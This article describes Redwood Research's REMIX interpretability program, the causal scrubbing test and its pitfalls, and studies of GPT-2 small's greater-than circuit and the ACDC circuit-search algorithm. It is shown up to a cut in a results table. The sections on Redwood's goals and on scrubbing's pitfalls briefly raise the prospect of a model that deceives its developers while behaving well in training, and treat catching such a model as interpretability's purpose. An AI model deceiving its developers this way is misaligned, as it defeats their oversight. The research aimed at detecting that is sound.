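# REMIX: Redwood Research's mechanistic interpretability program of winter 2022–23 and the research it produced

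## What REMIX was and how it was run

REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, was a paid research program that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran for about a month in Berkeley, California, in the winter of 2022–23. It focused on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by finding the internal computations that produce it. Participants did not need previous experience in the field. Redwood planned to train them for a week and then have them work in small groups to explain specific behaviors of small language models.

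*Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022), a call for applications published on 27 October 2022, is the source of most public information about how the program worked. It describes what was planned, and there is much less on record about what followed.

### Transformers, heads and circuits

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as reverse engineering a network into a complete specification of its computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. In 2022 nobody was close to doing that for a whole language model, so researchers worked on one behavior at a time.

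The models are transformers. A transformer takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For each position, it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Redwood expected most participants to study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and these 144 heads are few enough to examine one by one.

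One can draw such a network as a computational graph, with computations as nodes and the values passed between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers claim produces a given behavior. This claim implies that the rest of the network hardly matters for that behavior.

The induction head is a simple example. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace, and the token "Ada" appears again some sentences later. An induction head is an attention head that raises the probability of "Lovelace" by copying from the position just after the earlier "Ada". To find that position, it needs another head in an earlier layer. In the usual account, the earlier head records, at every position, which token came immediately before, and the induction head then matches the current token against those records. Induction heads had turned up in more than one model, but nobody knew whether that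 was typical. Nadeau and colleagues listed among the large open questions whether simple algorithms recur across many networks or each network is mostly idiosyncratic.

Redwood's own main example was more complex. After "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2 small predicts "Bob" rather than "Alice". Redwood's researchers named this behavior indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". They found a set of attention heads that roughly carry out a simple rule, which is to choose whichever of the two names has occurred only once. Some heads detect that "Alice" is a repeat. Others move that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group of heads attend less to "Alice" and copy "Bob" into the prediction. One finding Redwood highlighted was that heads pass along pointers as well as content, meaning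 that a head may copy the position of a piece of information rather than the information itself.

When the IOI researchers removed the influence of the circuit they had identified as mainly responsible for the task, the model's performance fell surprisingly little. Other heads had changed their behavior and made up for the loss, and the researchers could not yet explain how or why. Anyone attempting similar work therefore could not conclude that heads were unimportant just because deleting them had little effect.

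### Why Redwood thought that newcomers could do this work

This kind of research had been hard to spread across many people because the field had no agreed standard of evidence. It is often easy to guess what part of a model does, but much harder to tell whether the guess is right. Without such a standard, Redwood Research would have expected explanations from dozens of beginners to be unreliable.

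Redwood changed its mind because of causal scrubbing, a test it had just developed. According to Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation implies that certain values inside the network can be swapped for others without affecting the behavior being explained, so the test makes those swaps and checks whether the behavior changes. The test could reject an explanation but never confirm one. Nadeau and colleagues still expected it to make reviewing far more efficient. That seems reasonable, because few people in a large group of novices can tell a good explanation from a merely attractive one, and rejecting bad explanations mechanically saves some of their time.

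REMIX also had precedents to copy. Besides IOI, Redwood had applied causal scrubbing to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model and to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It reported that the method carried over to both fairly straightforwardly. Nadeau and colleagues conceded that the IOI analysis was much less thorough than earlier work on how an image model detects curves, but they took it as a sign that language models contain at least some circuits that researchers can locate and describe.

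Redwood had also written a library for manipulating neural networks, and computational graphs in general, which let researchers specify complicated interventions quickly. Redwood thought many of these experiments would have been painful and error-prone with other tools. Neural networks are easier to experiment on than what most empirical sciences study, though researchers know unusually little about the structures they are looking for. They can rerun a model exactly with one feature of the input changed, extract almost any internal quantity at any point, and run many inputs at once to see the average behavior.

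### What Redwood wanted from the program

Redwood's first goal was to produce research results. It had findings about IOI in one model but did not know how far they applied to other tasks or models. More studies would help settle that and show how well the existing techniques worked, and they might supply enough examples to build tools that partly automate the work. Studying each new behavior might also turn up a surprise like the pointers.

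Redwood also ran the program to recruit and train people. It thought it might hire participants who did valuable work, and that the others would learn skills useful elsewhere in interpretability and machine learning. The organizers also wanted practice at management, because they thought a huge collaborative project on AI alignment might be worth running at some point and wanted to learn how to run one beforehand.

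Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer and one of the organizers, wrote in the announcement that he personally expected the research to be worth the money spent and probably the organizers' time. He added that there were strong reasons to be skeptical, since it is odd for a large group assembled at short notice to make progress together. He wrote that the decision to go ahead therefore rested partly on the training and experience the program would provide. He also had doubts about the research direction, mainly that Redwood had picked its examples for being easy to explain.

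Redwood's longer-term hope was that a mature science of AI systems' internals might distinguish between two systems that behave identically on every training example, one because it is deceiving its developers and the other, in Redwood's phrase, "for the right reasons". Testing their outputs on those examples could not tell them apart.

### Who could take part

Nadeau and colleagues expected to accept 30 to 50 people. Applicants filled out a form, took programming tests from the assessment company TripleByte, and then had an interview. Redwood extended the deadline from 8 to 13 November 2022.

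Applicants did not need experience in interpretability, but they had to be comfortable with Python, linear algebra and a numerical library. REMIX would use PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. Anyone who did not understand the transformer architecture would have to work through preparatory materials and build a transformer first. Redwood was keen on people who had done empirical science of any sort, such as economics, biology or physics. It was looking for "rigorous curiosity", a drive to consider every way a model might be producing a behavior and to narrow the list by experiment. Applicants did not have to intend a career in alignment research or care about effective altruism, the movement that provided much of the field's early support.

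Redwood promised to cover housing and travel and to pay participants for their time. The announcement didn't give a figure for the stipend, so one reader, Angelina Li, asked for at least an approximate range. Redwood could not guarantee that it would sponsor work authorization for foreign applicants, which was an issue because REMIX was a research sprint with stipends and not purely a course. It was optimistic about foreign students already at American universities, and said that exceptional candidates from abroad might be able to visit later or take part remotely.

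The minimum stay was a month, and Redwood preferred people who could stay longer. Some participants would act as team leaders, arriving early to learn the tools, staying for about two months, and helping the others settle in and plan their research.

A requirement like this shuts some people out. In the comments under the announcement, a junior software engineer on the US East Coast who read AI research in the evenings complained that their employer would never grant a couple of months off for something of no use to the company. Another commenter suggested asking anyway, since several software firms they had worked for would have had no problem with it, and a former colleague had taken a year's sabbatical to drive around Europe. The commenter admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. The complaint still has some force, because Redwood hoped for a range of backgrounds, but a month or more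 in Berkeley around the new year suits students and people between jobs much better than it suits junior employees.

### The first week, and the weeks after it

The opening week was a course, with a prepared curriculum and participants programming in pairs. The approximate schedule followed Redwood's own recent research almost project by project:

| Day | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Monday | Use the software library to take networks apart: extract the output of single attention heads, or of "virtual" heads (two heads acting in sequence), and run interventions |
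| Tuesday | Reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model |
| Wednesday | Apply causal scrubbing to induction heads in the same model |
| Thursday | Reproduce some of the causal scrubbing results on the parenthesis classifier |
| Friday | Reproduce some of the IOI results in GPT-2 small |

By Friday evening a participant would have encountered the tools, the test and all three precedents, which is a fast pace for someone who had perhaps built their first transformer a few weeks earlier.

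Participants would then work in small groups to explore how a model, probably GPT-2 small, performs some behavior. They would form a hypothesis, evaluate it with causal scrubbing, refine it, and repeat. A few people might study somewhat larger models, or small transformers that had learned an algorithm instead of language. Participants would also present their findings and criticize those of other groups. The organizers told a prospective applicant that Redwood staff would direct the research by default, so participants didn't need to arrive with a research plan.

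Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research that participants submitted to its internal review, although they could explore with any techniques they liked. The plan relied heavily on a method that was only just being published.

Redwood deliberately left much else open. It might assign staff to maintain the tools full time, add optional weekend training days, or set up a shared wiki of observations about parts of the model, depending on what was slowing people down.

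REMIX's first week took its format from MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, had planned the first MLAB as three weeks of intensive machine-learning engineering in Berkeley in January 2022, for about 20 people. Redwood later reported that 28 took part. It ran a second round in August, which it had advertised as having room for about 40. Participants in the August round gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend a future MLAB to a friend or colleague. That rating is good evidence that Redwood could run a course, but weaker evidence about REMIX, in which the course took up only the first week and the rest was research with no known answer.

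### What is known to have happened

Redwood's later page about REMIX confirms that it was a month-long program on transformer models, which first ran in the winter of 2022–23. The exact dates are less certain. Nadeau and colleagues had expected most people to come in December, January or both. The organizers later told a prospective applicant that the largest cohort would probably gather in January, and that earlier arrivals would be grouped so that they could share a training week. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt place the bootcamp in about December 2022, with a week's vacation in the middle. That fits the plan, though Shlegeris's memory for such details is approximate. In the same conversation he says the first MLAB was in December 2021 and had about 40 participants, while Redwood's documents from 2022 give January and 28 participants.

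It is uncertain how many people attended REMIX, because Redwood gives no final count in its account of the program. Outside critics later wrote of 30 to 50 participants, but the announcement gave the same range, so they may have been repeating the planned figure. Redwood also doesn't mention a public release of the course in its account, whereas it offered the MLAB curriculum to anyone who asked. It did share the REMIX materials with an outside team that later looked for weaknesses in causal scrubbing. The team thanked Redwood for access to the materials, computing resources, and Redwood's implementation of the method.

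## The causal scrubbing method and tests where the right answer is known

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a neural network by experimenting on the network. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues described the algorithm in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* and applied it to two of the models on REMIX's first-week schedule. Nobody knows the true explanation of a trained model beforehand, so it is hard to tell how far to trust the test. An outside team later ran the method on artificial graphs they had built, where they knew the right answer.

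### The algorithm

A hypothesis consists of the model drawn as a computational graph, a much simpler graph called the interpretation, and a mapping from each node of the interpretation to a node of the model. Under the hypothesis, unpaired nodes of the model are irrelevant to the behavior.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is. The third number and another node, C, play no part. If the hypothesis is right, then on the input 5, 6, 7 one can replace A's output with its output on 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. One can also replace C's output with its output on any input.

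The algorithm makes replacements of both kinds throughout the network, working back from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its correct label.
2. Start at the output node and list the values that feed into it.
3. For each relevant value, pick a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent to the reference, meaning that the matching node of the interpretation has the same value on both. Compute the value by repeating the procedure one step further back, with the new input as the reference.
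4. Take the irrelevant values from a random input, using the same one for all the irrelevant values that feed a given node.
5. On reaching the model's inputs, stop, run the network forward with these values, and measure the loss against the label from step 1.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs. In each run, different branches of the network can receive different inputs, and testing Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about parentheses combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. This can make the method slow, because in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

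If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should do no harm, so a scrubbed loss above the original loss counts against it. Redwood put the result on a percentage scale:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The usual baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct labels at random. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means scrubbing raised it to the baseline. Scores can fall outside this range, and Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage is useful for comparison but not very meaningful as a fraction.

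A vague hypothesis can easily get a high score. If the interpretation is a single node that stands for the whole model and gives the right label, the algorithm performs no internal swaps and the score is 100%. A score therefore means little unless the reader also knows how specific the hypothesis is.

Earlier researchers had usually tested whether a component mattered by setting its output to zero or to its average. Chan and colleagues objected that this can put the network into states it never normally reaches. For example, if a model has learned to switch to a spare module whenever its usual one outputs zero, zeroing the usual module would make that module look useless. Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, which keeps the output realistic and removes only its connection to the current input.

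### Induction heads in a two-layer model

Redwood's post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the usual account of how induction heads continue a repeated sequence. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and copies values from the positions whose keys match. In the usual account, the query depends only on the current token, the value only on the token to be copied, and the key only on the output of a first-layer head that records the previous token.

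The researchers measured loss on web text, at tokens after which repetition tends to help predict the next token. The original loss was 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213, which served as the baseline. The percentages therefore describe the 0.053 reduction in loss that the induction heads contribute, not the model's whole performance, and aren't directly comparable with the parenthesis results below.

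| Hypothesis | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also counts the average attention of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Scrubs those heads again, but treats three of them as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
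| Also allows for some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The usual account recovered only 35%, and its weakest part was the query. The researchers suspected that the heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match, and letting queries and keys depend on three tokens raised the score. Exempting four heads from the test gave the highest score, 91%. The researchers found this unsatisfying and preferred the later hypotheses, which scored slightly lower but made more definite claims about what those heads do.

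When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads and asked them to guess the result, their guesses were close to 35%. They evidently knew that the usual account was a simplification. Scrubbing measured how much it left out, which a newcomer who had read only that account would not have known.

### The parenthesis checker

The other demonstration used the parenthesis classifier, a three-layer model with two heads per layer that takes strings of up to 40 parentheses. It classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly.

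Redwood believed that the model works from right to left, tracking the share of open parentheses from each position to the end of the string. A string is balanced if that share is exactly half for the whole string and at most half from every later position. In Redwood's account, two heads output the result of the first test (the count test), and another head outputs the result of the second (the position test).

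| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Two heads report the count test, one the position test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but the two heads also check that the string starts with an open parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
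| Adds how the other head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Chan and colleagues concluded that their broad claims held up well and that the detailed ones were partly wrong. Their own checks also show that the scores are hard to interpret. The hypothesis in the third row scored 88%, although they knew it was slightly wrong. It omits the check on the opening parenthesis, and they admitted that the score alone would not have revealed the omission. Scrubbing lowers the score of a wrong hypothesis only slightly when the feature it names is closely correlated with the one the model actually uses.

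In another check, they took a hypothesis that gave an important role to one first-layer head and fed that head random inputs instead. The score fell only from 88% to 84%, so most of the 88% was not evidence about that head.

Adding detail to a hypothesis permits more swaps and should normally lower its score, but in one clearly misleading result it raised the score from 77% to 84%. The more detailed version drew several parts of one value from separate inputs, which weakened a stray signal that had been causing errors. Chan and colleagues did not consider the improvement legitimate.

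After publication, one of the researchers pointed out a larger problem with the final hypothesis. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, more than twice as high. The researcher conceded that the original post should have included this comparison, but still thought the explanation meaningful. The model is extremely confident, so every error that scrubbing causes adds a lot to the loss, and recalibrating the scrubbed outputs would probably be enough to beat the constant guess.

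The accuracy figures give this defense some support. The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with about 74% for always answering "unbalanced". But the 72% depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A confident model's loss on shuffled labels is so high that almost any result looks good by comparison. With the constant guess as the baseline, the same formula gives about −113%.

A few months later, one of the method's creators wrote in the comments under Redwood's main post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%. With lower scores, they could not say whether the explanations were good enough for alignment work or too incomplete to be useful.

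### Graphs with known answers

The outside team that borrowed the REMIX materials published its results in March 2023 as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. The team wrote small programs as computational graphs, so the correct hypothesis for each program was a copy of it. It then altered the copy and checked whether the scrubbed loss rose.

Their first program added four digits in a fixed order. The team tested all 24 hypotheses about that order, with 10,000 resamplings, and the method worked as Redwood had designed it to. The true order had a loss of 0, and random labels gave 68.2. Swapping the two digits that the program adds first made no difference, because their sum is the same. Other changes raised the loss, and raised it more when the hypothesis got more intermediate sums wrong.

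The team then showed that the method tests what a node computes but not how it does so. If a hypothesis has a single node labeled "sort", any part of a model that sorts its input will pass, whether it uses quicksort or mergesort, two different procedures that produce the same sorted list. A commenter pointed out that this is a limit of vague hypotheses rather than of the method in general. A hypothesis that gave each step of quicksort its own node would score poorly if the model used mergesort. The team agreed, but said the mistake is easy to make in practice when a function has one obvious implementation.

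Which procedure a model uses matters most outside the test data, because two procedures that agree on every tested input may disagree on others. The team wrote that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". This is directly relevant to Redwood's hope of distinguishing a deceptive system from an honest one that behaves identically in training.

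The more serious failure is cancellation, in which scrubbing makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others, and the changes cancel out in the average. In one example, the correct answer is whether two bits differ, but the model returns the first bit. Scrubbing under the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit leaves the average error at about 0.5, which the team counted as 100% of the loss recovered. But random labels also give an error of 0.5 here, so the formula divides zero by zero and the percentage is undefined.

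Their other example does not have this flaw. The correct answer is the sum of a list whose last element is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model computes the sum and wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. Random labels give an error of 6. The false hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter, which allows scrubbing to replace it with the last element of another list:

- In 25% of cases +1 becomes −1. The model's sum is now 2 too low, the mistaken addition of 2 corrects it, and the error is 0.
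- In 25% of cases −1 becomes +1. The sum is 2 too high, the model adds another 2, and the error is 4.
- In the remaining 50% the element stays the same and the error is still 2.

The average is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which equals the original loss. Loss recovered is therefore (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%, even though the hypothesis treats as irrelevant a part of the input that changes every answer.

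The team made no claim about how often this happens in trained networks. It can happen only in a model that makes mistakes, because a model with almost no loss can't improve enough on some inputs to offset the damage on others. The parenthesis checker, with a loss of 0.0003, had almost no room to improve. A language model predicting ordinary text has much more, because most next words can't be predicted with certainty. The team therefore advised caution with models that do badly on the task under study.

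Redwood had already found ways its own test could give misleading results. In one example, Chan and colleagues imagine a guessing game with easy and hard rounds, in which a model guesses at random in easy rounds and declines to answer in hard ones. Someone proposes, falsely, that the model knows the answers in hard rounds. Scrubbing then treats a hard round as equivalent to an easy round in which the model guessed the hard round's answer. Half the time it swaps in that lucky guess, which gives the model a right answer it didn't know, and with the example's rewards the average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

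### Which number to measure

In a comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris suggested thinking of scrubbing as a way to derive a particularly strong prediction from a hypothesis and compare it with the facts. The prediction is that making all the permitted swaps together will leave the average output unchanged. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so some of them will pass. He regretted that Redwood had instead presented scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He was also not persuaded that scrubbing sets too high a bar, because he did not see how a hypothesis could be true if its prediction failed.

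This is a fair account of the logic, but it doesn't specify which prediction to check. Redwood's standard measure was the change in average loss. One commenter proposed averaging the size of the change on each example instead, which would expose the false hypothesis about the sum. Averaged over many swaps, the error falls from 2 to 1 on lists ending in +1 and rises from 2 to 3 on lists ending in −1, so the average size of the change is 1 rather than 0. The team also recommended looking at individual examples and reported that Redwood's researchers had begun to do so.

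Another commenter wanted to drop the labels and compare the outputs of the original and scrubbed models directly, for example by their KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Many different sets of outputs can have the same average loss, but the divergence is zero only if the outputs match.

A defender of average loss answered that researchers often want to explain why a model does well on average. Models contain random interference between their parts, and a divergence would penalize an explanation for failing to reproduce this noise. Chan and colleagues had made the same argument, noting that such a measure would require explaining even the outputs of an untrained network that does nothing interesting. The critic replied that what looks like noise on one dataset may matter on another. For example, a leftover memorized rule could have no net effect on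 the test data and still ruin the model's performance on other data.

The critic's argument about cancellation is stronger, because a divergence is never negative and so errors can't offset one another. The critic's other point also seems stronger for alignment, since much of what worries researchers is rare behavior outside the test data. Accepting these points will make nearly every explanation of a real model look worse. Neither measure would establish whether the claims about the model's internals are right, because a hypothesis can predict every output and still describe the wrong mechanism.

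Redwood's preferred remedy was to let an opponent add further structure to a proposed hypothesis, which forbids some of the swaps. If the average loss then changes a lot, the original hypothesis had left out something important. This would work in the guessing game, where the opponent could point out that the model declines to answer in hard rounds. It would not catch the false hypothesis about the sum, because whatever the opponent forbids, the remaining swaps turn +1 into −1 as often as the reverse, and the average error stays at 2. Catching it would require letting the opponent choose the replacement values. Always substituting +1 raises the average error to 3 and lowers the score to 75%. A commenter drew the same distinction in general terms, between forbidding swaps and choosing the single worst one. The adversarial scheme also had an unsolved problem, because the opponent might want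 to redraw the model as a graph incompatible with the original hypothesis.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford, including Atticus Geiger, had been developing a closely related approach called causal abstraction. It also pairs a simple graph with a network and checks the match by replacing internal values with those from other inputs. One commenter on Redwood's post first thought the two methods differed mainly in implementation, but later decided the differences were larger. Scrubbing gives each path through the network its own input, and it never compares the network's output with the simple graph's output. The commenter knew of cases where the two methods disagree about a hypothesis but was unsure how common or serious they are.

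Causal scrubbing did not become the standard test that Redwood had hoped for. Shlegeris later wrote that there had been little follow-up, and he now favored judging work on model internals by whether it helps with a practical task. Another commenter objected that there had been some follow-up. One example is ACDC, which was inspired by causal scrubbing. ACDC searches a model for circuits automatically, whereas causal scrubbing mainly tests a circuit that someone has already proposed.

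Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe causal scrubbing in terms of the more general theory of causal abstraction, along with path patching, sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability techniques. They also formally define graded faithfulness, the idea that an explanation can be true of a model to a certain degree. Redwood had tried to measure this with its percentages, but the definition does not settle how high a score an explanation needs before anyone should rely on it.

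## Studies of GPT-2 small that came out of the program

Redwood Research's page about REMIX doesn't list participants' results, so the best record of them is in the footnotes and acknowledgments of later papers. Two such papers, both from 2023, credit the program. One explains how GPT-2 small chooses a year to complete a sentence about a span of time, and the other introduces ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically.

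### A task about years

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 can sensibly continue. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did the work as part of REMIX. Alexandre Variengien, one of the IOI researchers, supervised it during an internship at Redwood. They credited the program with many of the paper's ideas, techniques and collaborations, and Redwood later continued to support them with computing and travel.

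The researchers filled the sentence with 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and with many different start years. They left out years like 1700, which GPT-2 reads as a single token, because the model would never see such a year split into "17" and "00". Their main measure was:

probability difference = (total probability of years after the start year) − (total probability of all other years)

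The score runs from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score, so the researchers also checked how sharply the probability rises at the start year. On average, the year just after the start year was 6.0 percentage points more probable than the year just before it. The model's probabilities jump right after the start year and drop again 15 to 20 years later. The researchers suspected that GPT-2 had learned from its training text how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

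### Finding the circuit

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which the IOI researchers had introduced, to find the parts responsible. Path patching feeds a different input through chosen paths of the network and leaves the other paths alone. For that input, they used the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A part that normally makes the years after 32 more likely will then make the years after 01 more likely, and many of those are wrong answers to the original prompt.

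To test MLP 10, for example, the researchers ran the model on the 1732 prompt but replaced MLP 10's contribution to the final prediction with its contribution on the 1701 prompt. The next layer still received MLP 10's original output, so any drop in the score measured only MLP 10's direct effect. Replacing its output everywhere would also have changed what later layers compute from it.

They tested all 144 heads and 12 MLPs in this way. The largest direct contributions came from one head in layer 9 and from MLPs 8 to 11, which are the last four because GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0. An MLP can't look at earlier positions, so some other part had to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. They then worked backwards by patching the paths that run through the MLPs, and found that MLP 9 relies on the layer 9 head and MLP 8 on six more heads in layers 5 to 8. The resulting circuit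 has seven heads and four MLPs.

The researchers then gave the real prompt only to the circuit and the 01 prompt to the rest of the model. They also did the reverse.

| Parts that receive the real start year | Probability difference |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 81.7% |
| Only the circuit | 72.7% |
| Everything except the circuit | −36.6% |

The circuit kept about 89% of the original score while most of the model received misleading input. With the circuit disrupted, the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones. These results are good evidence that the researchers had found the right part of the network. The 89% is measured from a baseline of zero, but the disrupted model scored −36.6%. Measured from that baseline, the circuit would recover 92%. The score is also an average, so gains on some prompts could hide losses on others. The researchers partly guarded against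 this by plotting the circuit's predictions for each start year separately.

### What the parts do

To see what each part contributes, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies the part's output by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final internal values into scores for tokens. On the 1732 prompt, the heads' output gives "32" a higher score than any other token in the vocabulary, so the heads appear to pass the start year along. MLPs 9 and 10 give higher scores to the years after it. MLP 11 gives higher scores to roughly the first 50 of those years, which limits how long the event can last.

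MLP 8 doesn't favor later years, and seems to prepare information for the MLPs after it. Replacing its direct contribution to the prediction reduced performance by 14%, while replacing its contribution through the later MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the reductions were 56% and 16%, respectively.

The researchers patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 and found that most have little effect. No single neuron could do the comparison, because each adds one fixed pattern of scores, more or less strongly, and the right pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than, and including more makes it sharper.

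### What stayed unexplained

Hanna and colleagues had a promising lead on how the MLPs make the comparison, but no conclusive account. When they reduced the values entering the MLPs to two dimensions and plotted them, the start years lay in order, increasing clockwise. The outputs of a head in the circuit had the same order, but those of an irrelevant head did not. These results suggest that GPT-2 might compare years by their position on something like a number line.

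The experiments gave little support to that idea. Removing the dimensions that carry the order barely changed performance. When the researchers erased all the information about the start year that a linear function could extract from the heads' outputs, the score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The ordering is real, but most of the model's ability survives without it, so the mechanism the plot suggests is probably wrong.

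They then tested the circuit on other prompts, again disrupting everything outside it. The model kept 98.8% of its performance on "The <noun> started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the two digits that vary, and 88.9% on a sentence about a range of prices. On a rising list of years it kept only 67.8%, because there the model also uses MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding these to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%.

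The circuit also activates where it shouldn't. Given "The <noun> ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number smaller than YY, but it uses the same circuit and predicts a larger one. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. On "17YY is smaller than 17", the circuit would give a right answer, but the model relies on other parts and repeats YY.

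These errors suggest that GPT-2 small has no general ability to order numbers. The circuit might even be a lookup table, with MLPs that have memorized which two-digit numbers come after which. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism somewhere between memorization and mathematics, since the model does at least identify many situations that call for a larger number and find the number to compare with. That seems fair, but the evidence fits a lookup table triggered by a loose set of cues about as well as it fits anything more mathematical.

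### Path patching in place of causal scrubbing

Redwood had planned to require causal scrubbing for serious research in REMIX, yet the main test in the greater-than paper is path patching. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, a Redwood paper that doesn't credit REMIX, set out the technique formally and described it as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. A hypothesis is just a list of the paths that matter. The researcher copies parts of the graph until every path has its own copy of the input, gives the original input to the listed paths, and gives one alternative input to all the others. The result is:

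proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output after patching) / (average change when the whole input is replaced)

This method needs only two inputs per run, so it takes less compute than causal scrubbing, but it tests only where a computation happens, not what the values inside it mean. In the greater-than paper, the claim that the heads carry the start year rests on the logit lens and on where the heads attend. Causal scrubbing could test that claim by replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt that has the same start year but a different noun. If the head passes on only the year, the swap should not hurt the model's performance.

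Causal scrubbing is a stricter test and can give much lower scores. When Variengien applied it to the IOI circuit, the scrubbed model kept on average 22% of GPT-2's original preference for the right name over the wrong one, and the results varied enormously between examples. He didn't really know how to interpret the figure, but his best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behavior, and that many other paths also matter but can't be described briefly. The greater-than circuit might also have scored much lower than 89% under causal scrubbing.

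Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the usual account of induction heads again, this time averaging the size of the change on each token so that gains and losses could not cancel. By this measure, the account explained 28.2%. Adding more paths raised this to 73.5%, partly because one of the heads also copies words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding words match.

They also found some independent support for the greater-than circuit. Given a prompt of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N. Two of the model's 144 attention heads were enough to recover 72.8% of this behavior, and both belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found using prompts about years.

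### ACDC

Finding the greater-than circuit took a long series of patching experiments, each chosen by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this process with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). They wrote that the work would have been impossible without Redwood's support through REMIX, and thanked Oliver Hayman, who worked on an earlier prototype during the program. They did part of the work at Redwood, and it is safer to call ACDC a project that REMIX supported than one that participants finished in a month.

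The user supplies prompts that produce a behavior, matching prompts that do not (the 01 prompts, for greater-than), and a threshold. ACDC then prunes the computational graph:

1. Start with the whole graph, at the output node.
2. Pick an edge that leads into the current node and replace the value it carries with the value from the matching prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the original model's, using the KL divergence.
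4. If the divergence has risen by less than the threshold, cut the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. After trying every edge into that node, move one node back towards the input and repeat.

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in their circuit.

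Conmy and colleagues also ran a broader test of how well different methods recovered the edges of circuits from earlier research, which they treated as correct. They compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts of the model to keep, and with HISP, which ranks parts by their estimated importance. The scores below combine results over many thresholds, and a score of 1 would mean perfect recovery. The docstring task, which researchers had studied in a smaller model, is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

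| Task and measure | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than, task's own measure | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
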